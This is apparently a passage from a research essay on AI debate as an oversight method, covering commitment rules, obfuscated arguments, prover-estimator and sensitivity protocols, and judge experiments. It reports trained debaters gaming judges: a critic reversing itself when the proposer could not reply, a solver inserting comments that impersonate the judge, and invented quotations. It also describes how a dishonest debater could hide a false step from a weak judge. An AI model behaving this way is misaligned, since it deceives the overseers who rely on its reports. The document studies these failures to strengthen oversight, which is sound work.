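A commitment store is much better at catching open reversals, and AI debaters have learned to make them. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes training on competition mathematics in which one copy of a model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Each side spoke twice. The critic learned to say in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then attack it as incorrect in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more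 and more correct solutions, although the solutions kept improving. The published results come from one set of runs with a single random seed.

If the critic's approval had gone into a commitment store, the rules could have required the critic to explain why it had changed its mind. That would probably have stopped this trick, but the critic could have started with a non-committal remark instead. The critics also made harsh, baseless criticisms from the start, which contradicted nothing they had said before.

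Holding a critic to its first opinion could hurt an honest critic, which may find a real error only on a second reading. In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky, who works on AI debate, suggests a related rule that every argument must appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. This would prevent ambushes, but it would also stop an honest critic from raising an error it had missed the first time. Letting the critic raise the error and the proposer reply seems fairer, and the charge for recursion already allows this if the proposer is willing to be charged for another round.

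### What researchers have tried with AI debaters

PERSUASIO, a debating program built by Robinson and colleagues, is the closest thing to a direct trial of these rules. It has a commitment store and a list of permitted replies. A debater asked whether something is so can assert it, assert the opposite or retract it. A debater asked for a reason can give one, make a further claim or retract the statement. However, the reply doesn't have to come immediately, so an evasive debater can put off answering.

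Crowd workers who compared excerpts rated all nine versions of the models as more persuasive than any of the 13 human debaters. But under the formal rules, a human came first, humans took five of the top ten places, and the two versions the crowd workers liked best fell to 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues conclude that fluent models argue less rigorously than they seem to. However, the models may have lost partly because they conceded too readily.

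The experiment can't show whether the rules help an honest debater, because the political topic had no correct answer. It also didn't include comparison debates without the rules.

Other experiments have used individual rules incidentally. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters were told that any argument they dropped would count as conceded and that contradicting themselves would damage their credibility. The experiment measured how confident the models were of winning, so it didn't test either rule.

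Carro and colleagues instead told their debaters never to concede or abandon the statement assigned to them. Because language models are trained to be truthful, the team worried that two models would otherwise drift towards the same position and merely word it differently. In training, however, debaters can concede too little. Elasky points out that a critic that gains nothing by conceding has no reason to do so, and a rule that requires concessions would have to reward them.

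## Can a rule of concession defeat obfuscated arguments?

A debater with an obfuscated argument answers plainly and never contradicts itself, so its opponent has no dodged question or changed story to catch. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the false step. The UK AI Security Institute's *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025) lists a solution to this problem among the things debate still needs.

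### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly confirm that such a number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself. The test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

The honest debater says that the number is composite. It reports the result of the test and gives a proof that the test works. The proof has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and if it is true, the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. (A composite number always has a factor no greater than its square root, so "above" need only run up to there.)

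One of the dishonest debater's two claims must be false. If the honest debater could tell which, it could split that claim's range in two, pick the false half, and repeat until it found a factor. It can't, so it can only reply that one of the claims is false and it doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can say the same about the two parts of the proof.

Recursion doesn't help the judge tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. After about 1,024 halvings, the dispute is about a single possible factor, which the judge can check by division. But an honest debater choosing halves at random would reach the real factor less than once in 10³⁰⁰ debates. In all the others, the dishonest debater's final claim is true. The steps the judge inspects therefore always pass if the argument is sound, and almost always pass if it is obfuscated.

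Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to cause trouble. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number. Failing to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the proof, while failing to find a factor would show very little.

They are more worried about ordinary subjects, where the two kinds of argument look alike. As far as they could tell, an obfuscated argument was possible for every physics question they had studied. An expert may feel that an argument is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from solving many problems, and a layperson can't check it step by step.

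Sound arguments can be long and fragile too. In two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of the argument took about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about the probability of any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. If a dishonest debater gives each of 30 necessary steps a 96% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are true is about 29%. To reject this criticism, the judge would have to tell a claim that is 96% likely from one that is certain, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

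### Nothing to hold the debater to

How the older rules would handle obfuscated arguments again has to be inferred from the rules themselves. A commitment store would record everything the dishonest debater says about RSA-2048, but none of those statements would openly contradict each other. Cross-examination wouldn't help either, because every saved copy of the debater, if asked whether there is a factor below *X*, would say no and mean the same thing by it.

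The dishonest debater's claims conflict with the theorem behind the test, so Hamblin's demand that a speaker resolve a contradiction looks more promising. But the honest debater can make this demand only if its opponent has accepted the theorem, and the dishonest debater will reject the theorem and say that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

Aristotle's rule, that an answerer must grant a well-supported generalisation or name an exception, favours the dishonest debater. As questioner, the dishonest debater could divide the range of a number's possible factors into a million intervals and ask about several hundred of them. The honest answerer has no reason to think any particular interval contains a factor. The questioner then asks it to grant that none of the million intervals contains one. The only exception is the interval that contains the factor, and the honest answerer can't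 name it because it doesn't know which interval that is.

The honest answerer might refuse the generalisation because it is no more plausible than the conclusion. A patient questioner can get round this by asking about each of the million intervals separately, because each answer is far more plausible than the claim that RSA-2048 is prime. On the looser reading of Aristotle, the answerer may offer a counter-argument instead of an exception, and the honest debater could then cite the test. But a dishonest answerer could also reply to a true generalisation with an obfuscated counter-argument. Dharmakirti's rule wouldn't help the honest debater either, since under it a questioner is at fault for not pointing out a real flaw.

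The opposite rule lets a debater doubt a step without giving a reason, as a questioner in an Islamic debate may. The honest debater can then ask for proof about one interval after another and never has to grant that the number is prime. But a dishonest debater can do the same to a long, sound argument, asking for a proof of each step, then for a proof of each step in that proof, until time runs out. If unproved steps count against the side that needs them, hardly any long argument can win.

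Burley's rule allows an answerer to doubt only what he does not know. The honest debater could say "I doubt it", because it doesn't know which interval contains the factor, but a dishonest debater who knew that a step was sound could not. The judge can't enforce the rule, though, because both debaters say the same thing and no one can check what they know.

The Tibetan answers are worse for the honest debater because they don't let it express doubt. If it goes by what is most likely, it accepts that the first interval contains no factor, then the second, and so on. Once it has accepted all of them, it can't deny that the number is prime without contradicting itself, and the questioner can shout "*Tsa!*" Yet it was right to be nearly certain that each interval contained no factor, and certain that at least one did. It can't express both opinions if it has to accept or reject every statement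 outright.

### Setting the opponent a similar problem

The honest debater might instead show that its opponent can't know what it claims to know. The June 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores this idea. The honest debater secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of its opponent where the product has factors. If the copy says that some interval contains none, the honest debater may be able to disprove this by revealing one.

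The copy could reply that it doesn't know. This would suggest that the dishonest debater didn't know about RSA-2048 either, but only if the two problems are equally hard. In the discussion below the post, its authors admit they don't know how to define that similarity usefully.

The method also requires problems that a debater can construct from a known answer. A debater can easily create a factoring problem by multiplying two primes, but some puzzles have no such shortcut. One example is finding an input that a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, turns into an output of a required form. The person setting that puzzle has to search for the answer like everyone else.

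### Putting probabilities on the steps

A debater can express near-certainty about each interval and certainty about the whole if it answers with probabilities. This is the idea behind prover-estimator debate, which three researchers proposed in 2025. A corrected version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, works roughly like this:

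1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice breaks the question down into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each one.
4. Alice scores if these probabilities don't fit Bob's previous estimate and she has correctly said whether that estimate was too high or too low. She loses points if she has the direction wrong.
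5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.
6. In the last round, the judge's own verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Here Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, whereas in earlier forms of debate Bob had to find the mistake in Alice's argument. Suppose she breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

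The proof shows that for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob can give probabilities that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. He needs only moderately more computing power than she has, provided that each step has few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2³*^q^*, where *q* is the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to train him, because its procedure for constructing his strategy needs the true answers at every stage, and nobody has them.

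An honest Alice needs a stable argument. Otherwise a dishonest Bob could give a badly wrong estimate for her main claim and make it fit by very slightly shifting his probabilities for the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε. ρ should be small. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem.

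If Alice has no stable argument, she can lose even when she is right. But an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments to avoid accepting obfuscated ones.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. In the comments, Barnes praises the proofs but says that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original account of the problem. A protocol can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted one that could also accept sound arguments that look obfuscated.

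The guarantee also depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. Irving says in the same discussion that this assumption is reasonable if Alice and Bob are the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models as estimator and prover, using questions about passages several thousand words long. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the estimator kept answering close to 50%, and the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support.

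Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't translate into something models can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The experiment is too small to establish this. The models had only one to eight billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the largest model trained for just 120 iterations. Guan and Hou also did not measure obfuscation, so we can learn little about it from their experiment.

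### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in which Bob doesn't estimate probabilities. He either picks a subclaim to challenge or shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive, meaning that errors in too few subclaims could overturn it. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a maximum sensitivity, a number of rounds, and a rule for drawing conclusions from subclaims, such as "accept the claim if most of the papers support it". The debate then runs as follows:

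1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She breaks it down into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If her answers don't lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is. If the figure is above the agreed maximum, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
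5. After the last round, the judge decides the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question support a statistical assumption. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports it. She says that 66 of them do. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 subclaims are false. A random check of one of the 66 finds a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. For any large number of papers, the figure for a claimed two-thirds majority is at least

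(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If the judge can check papers directly, ten independent checks will miss every false subclaim less than 6% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false subclaim would make her conclusion wrong. If there is only one, a random check has a 2% chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. He can instead win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive, without finding a false subclaim. The table applies the same calculation to other claims Alice could make.

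| Papers that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | False subclaims if the majority claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% | 50 |
| 55 | At least 6 | At least 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 | At least 41 | At least 46% | 2.2 |

The exact measure, fractional block sensitivity, works for any rule of inference. Call a set of subclaims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that allows this. When Alice claims 66 papers, every critical set includes at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 for each paper is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims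 50, each of those papers is a critical set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so the wrong answers form a critical set. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer is therefore at least 1/ρ.

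Bob needs to understand only how the subclaims support the conclusion, not which of Alice's answers are wrong, so Alice gains nothing by making the false ones hard to find. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

### How much the checking costs

If a paper is too complicated for the judge to assess, Alice has to break that subclaim down too. With *d* rounds, a false answer at the start leads to a false claim at the end with probability at least 1/ρ*^d^*, unless Alice has already lost. To catch her almost every time, the judge needs to run the debate about ρ*^d^* times, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

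For example, if each step has 99 subclaims and a sensitivity of 4, a three-round debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her. Over 300 such debates, she would escape detection less than 1% of the time, whereas checking every final claim would take 970,299 judgements. But the number of debates needed can rise quickly with depth, since after ten rounds the guaranteed chance of catching her in a single debate is about one in a million.

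The limits on depth and sensitivity work together against the argument that RSA-2048 is prime. If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a million intervals, all million subclaims have to be true, so the sensitivity is a million and Bob can object at once. If the debater instead halves the range each time, the sensitivity of each step is only 2, but reaching a single possible factor would take about 1,024 rounds, far more than any practical debate would allow.

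Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker must reach the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. The number of verdicts it needs, *m*, then satisfies

*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ*^d^*.

For three steps with a sensitivity of 4 and an error rate of 1%, the checker needs at least 63 verdicts. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and an honest Bob helps it. If it asks for too few verdicts, there is always some set of final claims that it will probably not look at, and changing their truth would change the answer. The proof assumes that every final claim is a different question.

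It also treats the judge as a black box, so the checker can ask for a verdict but can't use how the judge reaches it. Some results about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, avoid such limits by using the inner workings of a computation. Doing this with a person would require something like reading the code for human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether relaxing the assumption in some other way could help, or whether a protocol could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

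A second debater may not be necessary when an argument can tolerate some errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes protocols in which a single prover convinces a checker who consults the judge about only a few steps. These protocols work if the result would stay the same were a small fraction of the judge's answers wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 answers from the judge. The paper also cites a proof that no such method works for every computation, because when the result depends on every answer, the checker has to check them all.

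Bob's job in the sensitivity protocol is similarly mechanical, since a program could do the calculation and pick the subclaim. The debate still has an advantage because Alice can decide how to break a question down as she goes, while Chen and colleagues need a full description of the computation at the start.

### "No pervasion", "uncertain" and "too sensitive"

The sensitivity objection resembles the Tibetan reply "There is no pervasion." Both let the objector reject an argument without calling its conclusion false or identifying a false premise. The objection is even closer to Sakya Pandita's "uncertain", which specifically means that the reason leaves the conclusion open.

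But a Tibetan debater who gives either reply denies that the conclusion follows from the reason. Bob accepts that it does, because if 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, then most of them do. He objects that one mistake among those 50 subclaims would overturn the conclusion, and that nobody can rule out such a mistake without checking them all. His objection is a little like the reply that the reason is not established, except that he doesn't deny any part of the reason, and all of it may be true.

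After "There is no pervasion", the questioner can try to prove the pervasion, and the debate continues. But a sensitivity objection ends the debate, because Alice's answers and the agreed rule determine the result of the calculation. She can't save the argument by insisting that all 50 papers are sound.

A dishonest Bob therefore can't use the objection against every sound argument, the way he could use a general right to doubt. If the sensitivity is below the agreed maximum, he has to pick a subclaim and let Alice defend it. Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if she knows the answers to her subclaims and can keep the sensitivity of each step below the maximum.

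### Sound arguments that lose

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of sound arguments that the protocol excludes. If a proof needs all 30 of its steps, its sensitivity is 30, however certain each step is. Grouping the steps into stages lowers the sensitivity of each stage but adds rounds, so it doesn't reduce the amount of checking. Alice also loses if she truthfully reports that 50 of 99 papers support a claim.

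Claims that something is absent have the same structure. A contract contains no harmful clause only if every clause is harmless. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice these phrases. An honest debater who had read every clause of a harmless law could truthfully say that none was dangerous, but this argument would be as sensitive to a single error as a proof is.

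Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more reliable by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce mistakes about each clause, but a single harmful clause would still make the law unsafe.

Alice may sometimes be able to make a different argument for the same conclusion. For computer code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she provide enough tests to show that the program works even if Bob doubts any one of them. For mathematics, debaters could write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate only for less precise claims.

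Barnes hopes for a protocol that could also recognise when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there was one. A long proof may be trustworthy even though it depends on every step, because mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true. But they have no quick way to tell which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. Nobody has yet found a protocol that distinguishes these cases in general.

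It is also unclear how often honest debaters would need delicate arguments in practice. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Irving says that later experiments have mostly been too weak to detect the problem.

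## Does holding a debater to its word bring out the truth?

A student in Oxford who accepted "You are in Rome" as his positum could answer questions for an hour without contradicting himself, and so win the exercise even though the positum was false. An AI debater can defend a false answer in the same way, and it can also reread all its earlier statements before each reply.

### A consistent story can be false

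When a debater's commitments contradict each other, at least one of them is false. The judge learns much less from consistent commitments. Under Burley's rules, a questioner can take an answerer who has accepted one false starting statement (the positum) and lead him to grant almost any falsehood compatible with it, without any error in logic. Dharmakirti objected that silencing an opponent by trickery doesn't establish the truth, and neither does outlasting one by being consistent.

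In the prime-counting game, both debaters can split their totals into counts for smaller ranges that add up correctly, so a commitment store would show no contradiction on either side. The judge still has to check a range, and the commitments matter because they stop the dishonest debater from moving its error to another range just before that check.

In an obligatio, the positum took priority over any fact that conflicted with it, so the student had to deny that he was in Oxford. AI debate needs the opposite priority, so a debater should have to give up any commitment that contradicts a fact the judge has checked.

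### Will enough questions expose a falsehood?

One reply is that a false claim has false consequences, so a liar who wants to stay consistent has to keep making false statements, and sooner or later the judge will be able to check one of them. Suppose a student in Oxford claims to be in another city, and the questioner is in the same room. The student has to deny either that the questioner is in Oxford or that the two of them are in the same room, and any bystander can see that both are true.

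Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a precise version of this argument. In their example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. She picks one at random and checks the schedule against the original records. If the model's claim is false, the schedule fails at least one of the *J* requirements, so a single random check exposes the falsehood with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says.

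As in the example of the 99 papers, random checks work well only if many of the requirements fail. A skilled dishonest debater would therefore prefer a falsehood that causes few of them to fail.

The organiser also needs records that the model can't alter and a list of checks that it didn't write. If she asked only the questions its answers suggested, it could steer her away from the conflict. Zhang and colleagues therefore let her follow up on suspicious answers as long as a fixed share of her checks is random.

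In many disputes, nobody could write such a list. A claim about what a dead politician privately intended may not conflict with anything the judge can look up. Two incompatible answers can then fit all the checkable facts, and further questions won't show which is true.

Asking more questions also makes a true claim more likely to fail. The model may cite the wrong record, or the organiser may misread the right one. If each gets a check right 99% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed about an 82% chance of passing ten checks and about a 37% chance of passing 50.

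In one calculation, Zhang and colleagues assume that a correctly performed check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, and that the reviewer makes mistakes on at most 1.5% of checks at first and slightly more as the review goes on. They want the review to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Their bounds guarantee this only for reviews of two to eleven checks.

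### The cost of punishing corrections

An honest debater can contradict itself too, by making a mistake and then correcting it. Suppose it makes 30 claims in a debate and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 45% of its debates. Under a rule that any reversal loses, correcting a mistake would lose the debate, so training would reward the debater for defending its mistakes.

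The judge can't excuse every correction, because a dishonest debater could then take back a concession whenever its opponent was about to use it. But a debater that withdraws a reason for its own answer already weakens its case, so it needs little further punishment. Under Krabbe's form of retraction that carries a slight penalty, an honest debater could accept the penalty and continue.

Training can discourage honest concessions even when the rules allow them. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one critic was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding only lost it points. A critic told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

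### Debating without a position

Sakya Pandita thought some debates were worthless because the debaters had no position they wanted to uphold. He complains, in a passage that Hugon quotes in the *Journal of the International Association of Buddhist Studies*, about someone who can't maintain a doctrine but picks out a definition or a fragment of text and demands a formal argument. He calls this "the debate by which a childish person tests his knowledge." Elsewhere he dismisses people who debate only to test each other as "crafty people amazing the ignorant."

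This complaint is unfair to debate as an exercise, because a student may learn to reason more carefully by defending a falsehood, and nobody takes his answers as fact. The complaint has more force when people use debate to find out what is true. Carro and colleagues, like many researchers, assigned each debater a statement to defend. The judge can't infer anything from such a debater's refusal to back down, because it would have refused whether the statement was true or false.

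Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the debaters choose their own positions. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic decided whether to agree. Neither could change position after that. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Elasky and colleagues compared this with a format in which only the proposer argued. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the judge approved wrong solutions less often and rejected correct ones about as often as it did without the critic. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

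The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the argument that a debate needs some way to check claims against facts. A critic can find a test input that breaks a program, but the input helps only if the judge works through it.

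Elasky and colleagues also removed the later speeches, leaving the judge with only the solution and the critic's opening opinion, and this made no measurable difference. Rules that held the debaters to their words in later rounds would therefore have had little to improve in this experiment. Such rules might still matter in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not study.

### Letting the debaters agree

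Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and let the models change their answers. They gave hard multiple-choice questions to pairs of strong models and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. The questions came from three tests:

- GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines.
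- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very difficult questions in more than 100 subjects.

In the ordinary debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In Disagreement Resolution, both models had the shared aim of finding the right answer. The method borrows from human mediation, where a mediator encourages people to acknowledge valid points and narrow their dispute. Each turn went as follows:

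1. Each model read the other's last argument and identified the crux, the premise or step on which they disagreed.
2. It reconsidered how confident it was in each answer.
3. It kept its answer or adopted the other model's.
4. It wrote a new argument.

The discussion stopped when the models agreed or after five turns. A much weaker model, the judge, then read the transcript and gave its own answer. The table shows how often the judge was right, averaged over two pairs of debating models and two judges. For comparison, it also gives results for a format in which the two models argued without seeing each other's arguments, and the accuracy of the stronger model's first answer.

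| Test | Judge alone | Two separate arguments | Ordinary debate | Disagreement Resolution | Stronger model's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| HLE | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution did better than ordinary debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, debaters and judge. But a judge who ignored the discussion and always took the stronger model's first answer would have done slightly better still. On HLE, the judge also did better with two separate arguments than with either kind of discussion.

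To check whether the gains came from simply following the stronger model, Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that each model was right about half the time. Averaged over the same 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution then scored about 59% and ordinary debate about 42%. Always trusting the same model would have scored about 50%, so discussion under Disagreement Resolution did help. The exception was HLE with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where Disagreement Resolution scored only about 35% and the models settled on the wrong answer more often than the right one.

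The judge had very little effect on these results. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models agreed in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in all but two of those. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one of the pairs, ordinary debate scored about three points higher.

They also assume that both models are honest, and say that a dishonest model would make the two formats similarly vulnerable. But Disagreement Resolution seems more vulnerable, because a dishonest model could keep its answer on every turn and wait for the honest one to give in. If the honest model did, the judge would see both models agreeing on a falsehood, whereas in an ordinary debate one would still be arguing for the truth.

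### How much is a concession worth?

A concession is good evidence against an answer only if models give up wrong answers more often than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed its answer during Disagreement Resolution, and the rates below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Turns on which it gave up a right answer | Turns on which it gave up a wrong answer |
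|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions were almost no evidence that it had been wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking's concessions were better evidence. If it were equally likely to be right or wrong at the start of a turn, a concession would raise the chance that it had been wrong from 50% to about 64%, which is still weak grounds for closing a point. When Kimi started a turn with a wrong answer, it also kept that answer about half the time. Newer models may concede more selectively.

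Models may also need enough space to reconsider. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes tests in which researchers challenged small models' multiple-choice answers without giving a reason. When the models had to reply briefly, those that resisted mistaken challenges also tended to resist correcting their own errors. When they had room to reason, the two tendencies no longer went together, and in most settings the models corrected wrong answers more than they abandoned right ones. *Room to Reconsider* also reports that telling one model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. With short replies, the model gave up right answers 7.9% of the time without the instruction and 7.3% with it. A written rule about concessions may therefore need training or enforcement to be effective.

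Agreement within a group can be misleading too. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges, instructed some to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, and had them discuss a debate they had read. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas, the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

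Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did not help human judges either. Their accuracy was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it. Of the ways of combining human judgements, a vote weighted by confidence was the most accurate, at 65.3%.

These results make it harder to interpret a contest that ends when somebody concedes, as debates in PERSUASIO do. The study by Robinson and colleagues ranked debaters under formal rules and by 9,702 crowd judgements, and the two rankings put 88 of the 231 possible pairs in opposite orders. The person who came first under the formal rules was 15th with the crowd, and the crowd's favourite human debater was 20th under the formal rules.

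Robinson and colleagues also tested a version of each model in which several AI agents prepared the replies using a database of arguments. For all three models, this version ranked higher than the basic one with the crowd but lower under the formal rules. GPT-4o rose from third to first with the crowd but fell from fourth to 13th under the rules.

A high ranking under the formal rules may not reflect good arguments either. A debater could do well by never conceding, since its worst possible result would then be a draw.

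### Can training keep the judge accurate?

In the judge studies of 2023 and 2024, debate helped most when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues instead trained their solver and critic on problems the judge could see in full, and measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers as training went on. Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable. The solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, eventually in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

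To test whether a debater could learn to defend falsehoods, Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." With more training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as accurately as a normally instructed solver. This suggests that, with this judge, it was easier to win by telling the truth than by lying consistently. The same happened without a critic, so debate was not the only reason. An instruction to lie is also a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change.

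A rebuttal from the solver gave no advantage with the normal judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, it was most reliable after reading a solution, a criticism and a rebuttal, and least reliable after reading only the solution. The rebuttal helped even though the critic invented quotations and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

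*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict from the judge does not control what else a debater conveys during the debate.

A debater that can recognise the truth may still struggle to convince a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately with access to the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too erratic, for the critic to learn what would persuade it.
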